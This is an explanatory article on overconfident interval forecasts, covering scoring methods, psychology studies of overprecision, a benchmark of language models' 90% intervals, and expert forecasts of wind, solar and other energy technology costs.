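# Asymmetric tail errors and overconfident intervals in technology forecasting

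## What an interval forecast claims and how its misses are counted

An interval forecast gives a range of values for an unknown quantity and the probability that the true value will lie inside it. Analysts publish such ranges for the future price of solar power, the final cost of a software project and the scores that AI systems will reach on a test. Researchers who check these forecasts later often find that the true value falls outside the range far more frequently than the forecasters allowed for, and in some subjects most of the misses fall on the same side. Intervals that are narrower than the forecaster's accuracy justifies are overprecise. When most misses fall on one side, it is usually also because the middle of the forecast was too low or too high, or because its distribution left too little room for extreme values.

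In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI, and estimated that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the panel forecasts and counted three outcomes inside the stated ranges and two outside, both because AI had moved much faster than expected. Whether that is a poor record depends on how much probability the ranges were meant to contain, and on how often a well-calibrated forecaster would miss twice in the same direction.

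### Quantiles, coverage and outcome percentiles

A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a forecaster expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. The median is the 50th percentile. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the forecaster gives the outcome a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it.

Forecasters often give quantiles without using the word. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts), the median expert gave a 25% chance that a measure of company valuation per employee would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. Those figures are a 25th and a 75th percentile, and the range between them is a 50% interval,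 so the forecast gives the outcome a 50% chance of falling outside it.

Quantiles also let a forecaster leave more room on one side. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives a forecast of the longest software task that an AI system would complete about half the time by the end of 2026. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. The 80th percentile is about 16 hours above the median and the 20th about 9 below it, but both differ from the median by a similar factor (1.7 and 1.6), which suits a quantity that grows by doubling.

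The choice of quantiles for the ends of an interval matters because many different intervals hold 90% of the probability, including the one from the lowest possible value to the 90th percentile. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cites the view that intervals are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to compare when forecasters fix the coverage probability but not the quantiles.

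Coverage, or the hit rate, is the share of a set of intervals that contain the true value. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have a coverage of about 90%. Coverage doesn't measure which side the misses fell on or how far away they were. An analyst needs the outcome percentile for that, which is the percentile of the forecast distribution where the true value landed. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to anything above 75 and the true value was 75, the outcome percentile is 90.

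Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform. Over many calibrated forecasts it spreads evenly from 0 to 100, because the outcome should fall below the forecaster's 30th percentile 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Researchers with plenty of data can check this finely. The test in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026), for example, sorts outcomes into 1,000 bins of equal probability. Technology forecasters seldom have more than a few dozen outcomes, and often only a few quantiles for each. They can still use the method with wide bins whose edges are the reported quantiles. If an outcome lands exactly on an edge, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends adding half a count to each neighbouring bin.

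All of this assumes that the outcome is known. Six weeks after the 24-hour forecast, the evaluation group METR estimated that a new model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Given that uncertainty, the true value could lie below, inside or above a forecast range of 15 to 40 hours.

### Three faults and the records they leave

An interval can fail because its centre is wrong (location bias), because it is too narrow, or because the distribution behind it has too thin a tail. The table shows the record that each fault would typically leave in twenty forecasts, with a calibrated column for comparison. In the next two columns, the forecaster uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) but either centres it one standard deviation too low or makes it half as wide as it should be.

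| Where the outcome landed | Calibrated | Centre too low | Half the right width | Upper tail too thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5th to 25th | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 25th to 50th | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 50th to 75th | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 75th to 95th | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Location bias also shows inside the intervals. All five misses lie above the range, and most of the hits lie above the median, so seventeen of the twenty outcomes are above it in total. On a chart with equal bins, the bars rise from left to right in the triangle shape that *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives as the usual sign of bias. In technology forecasting, such a record means that forecasters underestimated progress if a higher value is better, as with a test score, and overestimated it if a lower value is better, as with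 a cost.

A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow misses too often on both sides, so a histogram of where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions is U-shaped. In a worked example in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), forecasts with 0.75 times the correct spread produce this U, and forecasts with 1.25 times the correct spread produce a hump in the middle. If the errors are normal, 90% intervals contain 78% of outcomes in the first case and 96% in the second.

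The thin-tail column is identical to the calibrated one, so the fault is easy to overlook. The problem is how far the single high miss fell outside the interval. Suppose a forecaster used a normal distribution to give a 90% interval of 30 to 90, and the outcome was 147. The forecast gave a value that high about one chance in a million. Such outcomes do occur when the true distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more probable than under a normal distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 2, doubling x divides that chance by four. Under a normal distribution, going from the 95th percentile to twice its distance from the centre divides the chance by about a hundred. Budget overruns on IT projects can also have fat tails.

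Real forecasting records contain both faults, and the forecaster's tools can add to them. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant in a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind complained that the interface capped how wide a distribution could be. The forecaster thought that without the cap, there was a 40% chance that the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, would have fallen inside the 90% interval. The 50.3% that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile. A wider range might have fixed the MMLU forecast, but the MATH forecast needed a higher centre or a longer upper tail.

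Checking the extreme cases separately for thin tails is easy to do badly. According to *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), which covers predictions of peak winds, such checks are valid only if the analyst chooses the subset without regard to the outcomes. An analyst who picks cases because something astonishing happened will find that the forecasts were too low, however good the forecasters were. This section opened with the FrontierMath forecast because it missed, so that forecast alone is not evidence about forecasters in general.

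### How many misses are too many

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 90% intervals should miss two on average, but the number varies considerably by chance. If the outcomes are independent, the forecaster gets three or more misses about 32% of the time, four or more about 13%, five or more about 4%, and six or more about 1%. Three misses out of twenty are therefore consistent with good calibration, while six are hard to attribute to chance.

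The test often fails to detect overconfidence. A forecaster whose 90% intervals actually catch only 70% of outcomes will miss six or more times in only 58% of twenty-forecast records, so a short record that looks acceptable is weak evidence of good calibration.

Which side each miss falls on provides a separate check. If a miss is equally likely to fall above or below the interval, the probability that six misses all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 1/32, or about 3%. Both checks together imply that six or more misses, all on the same side, would occur by chance in roughly one record out of 3,000.

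Todd's record is much too short to establish overconfidence or a tendency to miss in one direction. If those five ranges had been 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more about 8% of the time, and two misses would fall on the same side half the time.

### One boom, many questions

These probabilities assume independent outcomes, which are rare in technology forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% intervals for twenty AI questions, and there is a 10% chance of an investment boom. If the boom comes, each outcome has a 50% chance of landing above its range. If it does not, none lands above and each has a 1 in 18 chance of landing below. Each interval then misses high 5% of the time and low 5% of the time, as a 90% interval should. Yet six or more misses, all on one side, occur about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if the outcomes were independent. This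 can happen without any mistake by the forecaster, because the boom affects all twenty outcomes at once.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, met the same problem with economic growth. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts of annual growth by ten institutions, but cover only 32 target years. In their model, two forecast errors are independent if the periods from forecast date to target date do not overlap, and usually dependent otherwise, so the errors for any one year form a cluster. A recession that nobody foresaw, for example, causes errors in all of that year's forecasts. For judging calibration, such a data set is worth closer to 32 independent observations than to 1,307.

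Todd's misses also share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and Todd often set forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend held. Two misses caused by the same wrong guess about a trend count for little more than one, and fifty AI questions resolving in the same year would have much the same weakness. Misses count for more when they come from different decades and largely unrelated technologies.

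### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage is also a flawed measure of quality because a forecaster can get it right without knowing anything. A range of 0% to 100% for a test score always contains the outcome. Someone who wanted a hit rate of exactly 90% could give that range for nine tests and an impossible range of 101% to 102% for the tenth.

The interval score removes the incentive. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* traces it to Dunsmore in 1968, Winkler in 1972 and Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. For a 90% interval it is

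score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the outcome lies outside it

and lower is better. When the outcome lies inside, the distance is zero and the score is just the width. Suppose the outcome is 75. The interval 40 to 60 has a width of 20 and misses by 15, so it scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320. The interval 30 to 90 contains the outcome and scores its width, 60. Had the outcome been 50, the narrow interval would have won, 20 against 60. The narrow range is thus a gamble: it saves 40 points when both ranges hold and loses 260 when the outcome is 75. With only those two outcomes possible, the gamble pays if 75 comes up less than about 13% of the time.

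For a 90% interval, only a multiplier of 20 makes the 5th and 95th percentiles the best ends to state. If a forecaster raises the upper end by one unit, the extra width always adds 1 to the penalty, but the penalty for a miss falls by 20 whenever the outcome lies above the range. Raising the end therefore lowers the average penalty as long as the chance of an outcome above it is more than 1 in 20, which makes the 95th percentile the best upper end. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5th. Statisticians call such a score proper because forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Krüger and Plett give the general multiplier for a κ% interval as 200/(100 − κ), which is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% one.

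The average score for a set of 90% intervals is their average width plus 20 times the share of misses times the average distance of those misses from the interval. In Krüger and Plett's simulations of 80% intervals, their most flexible statistical method produced intervals about 3% narrower than the ideal ones in the smallest sample. Its coverage was 76%, compared with 80% for the ideal intervals. Its average score was 6.01 against 5.58, about 8% worse, because the extra misses added more to the score than the narrower width removed.

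The penalty grows with the distance of the miss, so the score also reflects tails that are too thin, which a count of misses cannot show. The interval 30 to 90 with an outcome of 147 scores 60 + 20 × 57 = 1,200. Scores in different units, such as dollars for a cost and percentage points for a test result, cannot sensibly be averaged. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) divides every length by a constant, so that measuring in feet or in metres makes no difference. Ranges with no upper limit have an infinite width, and a single one would make the average infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) therefore scores only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately.

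A forecaster with one narrow range that holds and another that misses badly can do worse overall than one with wider ranges. *AI forecasting two years in* compares Hypermind's forecasts of AI scores, which closed in August 2022, with those on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Hypermind did better on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. The comparison favors Metaculus overall, partly because Hypermind's forecasts for both MATH and MMLU had failed in the same way the year before.

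## People and language models asked for 90% intervals

Psychologists have studied interval estimates for decades using questions with known answers, so they can check each response immediately. They ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, for example, the population of Spain or the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. One person can give dozens of ranges in a sitting, so these studies avoid the tiny samples that weaken most technology-forecasting records. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier work in which 90% intervals typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time.

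### Experts and novices on the same questions

Most of those studies asked undergraduates about things they had little reason to know, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. Technology forecasts usually come from specialists, and there was less evidence on them. In a 1992 study by Russo and Schoemaker, professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals that typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time, but the study did not compare them directly with novices. Önkal and colleagues made that comparison in 2003, using forecasts of exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and coverage ranged from 40% to 56% across professionals and novices. Auditors did much better in a 1982 study, where their 98% intervals for account balances contained the true value 93% of the time. But the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise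 their answers, so their knowledge of auditing may explain little of their success.

In the autumn of 2002 McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 IT professionals for 90% intervals on the same 40 questions. Twenty questions concerned the university and twenty the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The groups also differed in age, education and sex, and a simple comparison would have mixed those differences up with expertise. Half the questions in each set asked for a percentage, such as Apple's share of the operating-system market (1.43%), and half asked for a quantity, such as the number of personal computers shipped in 2001 (134 million). The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses in 40, but on average people missed about 24.

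| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Coverage, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| Distance from midpoint to true value, both kinds | smaller | larger |
| Width, percentage questions | narrower | wider |
| Width, quantity questions | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges had more accurate midpoints than the novices', but their coverage was not reliably higher because the ranges were also narrower. An interval contains the true value when its midpoint is off by no more than half its width. Suppose a novice's 90% intervals contain the true value 41% of the time and the midpoint errors follow a bell curve. Halving the typical error while keeping the width the same would raise coverage to about 72%, but halving both would leave it at 41%. The experts narrowed their ranges by nearly enough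 to cancel the gain from their more accurate midpoints.

Results for the quantity questions differed slightly, mainly because of the students' answers about the IT industry. On those questions, the students' guesses were further off than the professionals' and their ranges were narrower. The true values averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that people struggle to make a range wide enough when the numbers are so large.

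The experts' poor coverage may not be explained by questions that covered their field but did not resemble their work. An IT professional can know the industry without ever having to estimate Apple's market share. But the currency forecasters of 2003 faced questions much closer to their daily work, and their coverage was no better than that of the amateurs.

McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict how often the first groups' ranges had contained the true answer on the percentage questions. The students guessed about right for novices (48%, against an actual 41%) but expected experts to reach 75%, against an actual 44%. They correctly predicted that the experts' ranges would be narrower and better centred. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference, because a client can see at once that a range is narrow but may wait years to find out whether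 it contained the true value, and needs many ranges to judge the hit rate. Russo and Schoemaker described an American manufacturer that planned a factory's capacity around its marketing staff's sales range. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier article also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that in some cases people's ranges were only 40% as wide as their accuracy called for. If errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals of that width would contain 49% of true values, which is in the middle of the usual results. By the same calculation, the 41% that McKenzie and colleagues found on percentage questions corresponds to intervals about a third of the right width.

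Inconsistent widths could explain part of the shortfall, even without any tendency towards narrow ranges, because ranges that are too narrow lower the hit rate more than equally oversized ones raise it. Suppose half of someone's ranges are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow. With normal errors, the wide ones contain the true value 99% of the time and the narrow ones 59%, for 79% overall. That is 11 points below the 90% target, while the experiments found shortfalls of 30 to 60 points. Soll and Klayman concluded that variability plays a part but that the main cause is systematic narrowness.

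A second explanation is that people search their memory for evidence that fits the answer they already have in mind. Someone who first thinks of 1850 for the balloon flight will then recall things that make 1850 plausible, and will end up surer of it than the evidence warrants. Asking for each end of the range separately should help, because a question about the earliest plausible year prompts people to look for reasons the date might be early. Soll and Klayman found that overconfidence depends heavily on whether people answer a single question for the whole range or separate questions for its low and high ends, with or without a third for the median. In one comparison of 80% intervals, coverage was 39% when people gave the range in one go and 57% when they gave the two ends separately. The change fits the memory account but does not prove it, because a preference for informative answers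 would produce the same change.

That preference is the third explanation, which Yaniv and Foster developed in the 1990s. Suppose one person estimates that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000 and another says $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, only the second range contains the price, yet many people would still prefer the first because it is useful to a buyer. People who want to be useful will therefore give narrower ranges than their beliefs support.

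### Narrow beliefs or narrow answers

If people narrow their answers to be useful, as the third explanation holds, their underlying beliefs may be reasonably calibrated, and a better question could recover them. The other two explanations don't have this consequence. Dorst and Mandelkern argue for the third in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, noting that people give ranges of much the same width whatever level of confidence the experimenter asks for. In one study, 99% intervals were statistically indistinguishable in width from 75% intervals. They also cite an experiment in which people gave ten 90% intervals each and then estimated, on average, that six were correct. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, describe a similar result by Teigen and Jørgensen, whose participants expected their own 90% intervals to be correct about half the time.

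Dorst and Mandelkern's theory also accounts for the effect of asking for each bound separately. Suppose the question is which of ten bands, each 10 million people wide, contains the population of the United Kingdom. "60 to 80 million" rules out eight bands and "50 to 100 million" rules out five, so someone who wants to be informative will prefer the first. But if the question is which number the population exceeds with 95% confidence, "60 million" and "50 million" are equally specific, so informativeness gives no reason to narrow the range. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated agents whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated but who traded accuracy against informativeness when they answered. The agents' ranges became overprecise even when they valued informativeness only modestly.

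Readers of the article objected that people may well prefer a rough range in conversation but have no reason to give one when an experimenter explicitly asks for 90%. One reader suggested that people usually give ranges they are about 50% sure of in everyday life, and carry the habit into the laboratory. Dorst largely agreed. However, an older result counts against this suggestion. When Alpert and Raiffa asked for 50% ranges, in a study quoted by the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), only a third of the true values fell inside the ranges. Half should have done so if people were simply giving their usual 50% range.

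Another reader said that the behaviour would count as irrational if people understood the task and had money at stake on their calibration. Dorst replied that most studies do not pay for honest ranges, and that it is hard to see how they could, since people can game any reward based on the hit rate alone. An experimenter could reduce this problem by paying according to the interval score, which rewards honest ranges.

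Even without that experiment, some evidence suggests that the beliefs themselves are too narrow. The people who expected six of their ten ranges to hold were still too optimistic if their coverage was the usual 40% to 60%. McKenzie and colleagues likewise note that, across several studies, people's estimates of their own hit rate fall between the level requested and the rate they achieve. So the wording of the question accounts for some of the gap between those two rates, and overconfidence for the rest. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore inferred how precise people thought their knowledge was from how they adjusted a single best guess, without asking for ranges, and still found too much confidence.

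### Wide distributions that are still too narrow

In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance devices whose probabilities are known exactly, such as a board of staggered pegs where a ball bounces down into one of a row of bins. People's distributions were flatter than the true one, with too much probability on the bins at the edges. Yet in the same experiments, their confidence intervals were too narrow to reach their stated coverage. Moore and colleagues concluded that the low hit rates could not come from subjective distributions that are too narrow.

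*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, including Moore, 2023) resolves the contradiction. A forecast has to account for both the variation in outcomes, such as a city's daily temperatures, and the forecaster's uncertainty about that variation. Suppose daily highs have a standard deviation of 10 degrees around their average, and a forecaster's estimate of that average is off by a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The forecast's standard deviation should then be the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14 degrees. A forecaster who uses 12 has a distribution wider than the spread of daily highs but still too narrow, and their 90% intervals would contain the actual high 84% of the time.

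Soll and colleagues tested this on everyday quantities. In the first experiment, 594 people divided probability among a set of categories for a randomly chosen case, such as the commuting time of a full-time worker in Philadelphia. The researchers paid them according to a score that rewards honest probabilities, and drew the cities at random so that trick questions could not produce the result. Participants' confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy. This result matters for Dorst and Mandelkern's argument because participants were overconfident even though they did not have to name a range.

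The researchers also told about half of the participants the median of the real distribution. Those participants placed their probabilities more accurately, but spread them no more narrowly than people who had to guess the median. Both groups spread their probabilities about as widely as outcomes really vary.

The third experiment, with 960 people, isolates the mistake. One group estimated what share of a city's workers fell into the most common category of commuting time, whichever that was, and answered similar questions about incomes, ages and other subjects. Their average answer was 42%, and the true figure was 41%. Another group picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. That chance has to be lower, because they might have picked the wrong category. Their average answer was 41%, and the true figure was 28%. People judged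 the variation in the world accurately but made almost no allowance for their own uncertainty about which category was most common, though those who felt less sure of their pick did give lower probabilities.

If technology forecasters make the same mistake, their intervals will account fairly well for the scatter of past results around a trend but leave out their doubt about the trend itself. The intervals would usually contain the outcomes while the trend held, then miss them together when it broke.

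### Whether a better question fixes it

Because the format matters, researchers have looked for one that eliminates overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed in 2010 that people assign probabilities to a full set of fixed bins, much as Soll and colleagues' participants did, and found the results better calibrated than single ranges. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite earlier claims that full distributions sometimes remove overprecision completely. But in their own experiments, first described in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (2019), people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences and showed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets, and those who had first filled in a distribution were usually more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed.

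Both findings can be right. Bins can lead someone to give some probability to outlying values, which widens the range, and also make them more confident in the team they expected to win. The first effect matters more to a forecaster who needs a range. But the 10-point excess in Soll and colleagues' first experiment appeared with bins, so the format reduces the problem without eliminating it. Researchers who interview specialists about future energy costs have to choose among the same formats.

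It is hard to correct narrow ranges just by telling people to widen them. Alpert and Raiffa urged, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractiles are quantiles), but they also warned that how much widening was needed varied a lot by question and by person. The 2025 blog post points out that someone who knows that ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, and then cannot tell whether to widen them again.

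Estimates of how much people need to widen their ranges also differ. Ranges 40% as wide as they should be need to be multiplied by 2.5, but Dorst and Mandelkern cite factors between 5 and 17 for reaching a true 90% hit rate. Under a bell curve, a factor of 5 would mean that the original ranges contained the true value only about 26% of the time, which is lower than studies usually find. The larger factors make more sense if errors have fat tails, because the last few points of coverage then require much wider ranges.

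### The same question put to language models

Large language models now make forecasts too, and researchers have begun to check their confidence on numerical questions. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FOReCAst*, tested models' predictions and stated confidence on questions about yes-or-no outcomes, timing and quantities. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked models directly for 90% intervals.

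An automated pipeline turned news articles into 1,000 questions with numerical answers that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. One was about the size of the year's shortfall in silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. All eleven models' training data ended before September 2025. In the main version of the test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles any number of times before answering. It then gave a low end, a median and a high end as separate numbers, which is close to the format that helps people.

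None of the eleven reached 90%. The table gives the coverage of eight of them.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Chance cannot explain the shortfall. If the questions were independent, a calibrated model's coverage would vary by about one percentage point either way. Even if news stories overlapped so much that the 1,000 questions held only as much information as 100 independent ones, coverage would vary by about three points. The best model fell almost eleven points short. If the errors were normally distributed, the best model's ranges were about three-quarters as wide as they should have been, and the worst model's about half.

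Qin and Andriushchenko interpret the results as overconfidence, which is probably right for most models, but coverage alone cannot distinguish narrow ranges from badly centred ones. Their second measure, the interval score, helps. It is computed on logarithms so that forecasts in dollars and deaths can be averaged together. Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly relative to its coverage because its ranges were fairly wide and still missed. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage.

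The headline figures may also overstate coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by looking up a fact, yet two of the three examples they print concern numbers that were public before September 2025. These are the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash and the annual sum that rich countries agreed in November 2024 to provide in climate finance by 2035. A model that can search should get such questions right, so coverage is probably lower on questions whose answers were not yet public. Consistent with this, coverage was about 86% on questions where models searched once and 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searches are a sign of harder questions. All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, but not wide enough to maintain coverage.

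Coverage was lower for large values, as it had been when the students answered questions about billions of dollars. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was over 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%.

More information improved the models' coverage, although it had hardly improved the experts' on percentage questions. The models' coverage rose when they received background on the question, and generally rose again when they could search, most of all for the weaker models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Longer reasoning gave mixed results. With background but no search, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, and the companies have since released newer ones, so the best coverage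 today may be higher than 79%.

Qin and Andriushchenko also removed the words that asked for 90% and let the models choose their own level. Coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6, so explicitly asking for 90% added only about seven points. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had coverage below the requested level at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the gap grew with the level. They widened their ranges as the requested level rose, which people often fail to do, but not by enough.

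## Expert forecasts of energy technology costs

Energy researchers have asked specialists for ranges of future costs since the 2000s, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The questions are much closer to the experts' work than Apple's market share was to the IT professionals' work, and they concern costs years ahead, whereas the currency forecasters predicted only a week ahead. Most costs turned out lower than the experts expected, and wind power costs fell below even the experts' low-cost case.

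### How an elicitation is run

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability distributions from specialists. The US Environmental Protection Agency began using the method in the 1970s, and energy researchers later adopted it to help governments decide which technologies to fund. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts had estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030.

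One of the 16 was an online survey on nuclear power by Harvard researchers, described in a manuscript version of the article by Nemet and colleagues. The experts first read background material on nuclear costs and public research budgets, then worked through short lessons on overconfidence, the tendency to give familiar experiences too much weight, and what a percentile is. The overconfidence lesson used a well-known chart showing how badly scientists had judged the uncertainty in their estimates of the speed of light. The experts then gave their 90th and 10th percentiles, followed by the median, so that they would not start with a best guess and stay close to it. Finally, they imagined futures in which the true cost fell outside their range, and they could change their answers.

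The experts also gave separate answers for different levels of public research spending. To score such a forecast later, an analyst must decide which spending scenario came closest to what governments spent.

The cost in question is usually the levelized cost, which is the average price per unit of electricity that a plant must earn over its life to cover all its costs. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy*, built it from five numbers that each expert supplied: the cost of building the plant, its yearly running cost, its capacity factor (the share of its maximum output that it actually produces), its lifetime and its cost of finance. In simplified form,

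levelized cost = (building cost × annual charge + yearly running cost) / yearly output

where the annual charge is the share of the building cost that the plant must earn each year to repay its investors and pay tax. Suppose a wind farm costs $1,500 per kilowatt to build and $40 per kilowatt a year to run, has a capacity factor of 40%, lasts 25 years and pays 7% for its finance. Under the survey's tax assumptions the annual charge is about 8.1%. Each kilowatt must then earn $122 plus $40 a year and produces 3.5 megawatt-hours, so the levelized cost is about $46 per megawatt-hour.

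A forecaster who leaves out some of these inputs will tend to predict too high a cost, because the expected improvement in each one makes electricity cheaper. The median answers for onshore wind in the 2020 survey were that by 2035 building costs would fall 15%, running costs 14% and the cost of finance 4%, while capacity factors would rise 10% and lifetimes 9%. In the example, those changes cut the cost from $46 to $34, a fall of 27%, which was also the median expert's overall answer. A forecaster who considered only building costs would have predicted a fall of 11%.

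### Six technologies checked against 2019

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the first systematic check of expert forecasts of energy technology costs against real costs. They collected 25 sets of elicitation data from 2007 to 2016 and had observed costs for six of the technologies. According to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, these were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water.

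For comparison, Meng and colleagues ran four statistical models that extend a technology's past cost trend, either over time or as its installed capacity grows. They used the models to make hindcasts, each starting from a past year and using only the data available up to then. They compared the forecasts with observed costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast.

The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the researchers works. Some of the expert ranges did contain it, and the four models varied in how often theirs did. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies.

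For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual 2019 cost, so both methods underestimated progress. The exception was probably nuclear power, which has long cost more than forecasters expected.

Five of six medians erring in the same direction is weaker evidence of a one-sided tendency than it sounds. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the technologies were independent, at least five of the six would err in the same direction about 22% of the time. But the technologies are not independent, since two are wind power and two are electrolysers. It may be fairer to count four families, three of which erred in the same direction. At least three of four would do so by chance more than half the time.

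The gap in coverage between experts and models is more informative, because both forecast the same decade. One reason to discount it slightly is that the experts did not know the outcome, while Meng and colleagues chose their models after it was clear that solar and wind costs had fallen along fairly steady trends. Restricting a hindcast to old data does not remove hindsight from the choice of method. Meng and colleagues also caution that the comparison covers few technologies, and they do not conclude that models beat experts in general.

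They also produced forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'.

### Wind costs after 2015

Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, led surveys of wind specialists in 2015 and 2020 that show one forecasting miss and how experts responded to it. In both, respondents gave a best guess, a low-cost case with a 10% chance that costs would be lower still, and a high-cost case with a 10% chance that they would be higher, so the low and high cases mark the ends of an 80% interval. The table combines results from Berkeley Lab's *Experts Anticipate Significant Continued Reductions in Wind Energy Costs* (2016) and *Experts' Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021). Each pair of percentages is the range across onshore, fixed-bottom offshore and floating offshore wind, not a forecast interval.

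| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 163 of 482 | 140 of 645 |
| Starting year for costs | 2014 | 2019 |
| Best guess, 16 years ahead | 24–30% cheaper | 17–35% cheaper |
| Low-cost case, 16 years ahead | more than 40% cheaper | 38–53% cheaper |
| Best guess for 2050 | 35–41% cheaper | 37–49% cheaper |
| Low-cost case for 2050 | more than 50% cheaper | 54–64% cheaper |

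By 2019 and 2020, the actual costs of both onshore and offshore wind power had fallen below the low-cost case from the 2015 expert survey. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what the 2015 experts had expected, yet both groups predicted similar percentage falls from their starting costs. This implies that the starting cost fell by roughly 45% between the surveys, though part of that drop may come from a change in the questions, since in 2015 the experts could choose whether to state a starting cost. By comparison, the 2015 group's best guess was a fall of 35% to 41% over the entire period to 2050.

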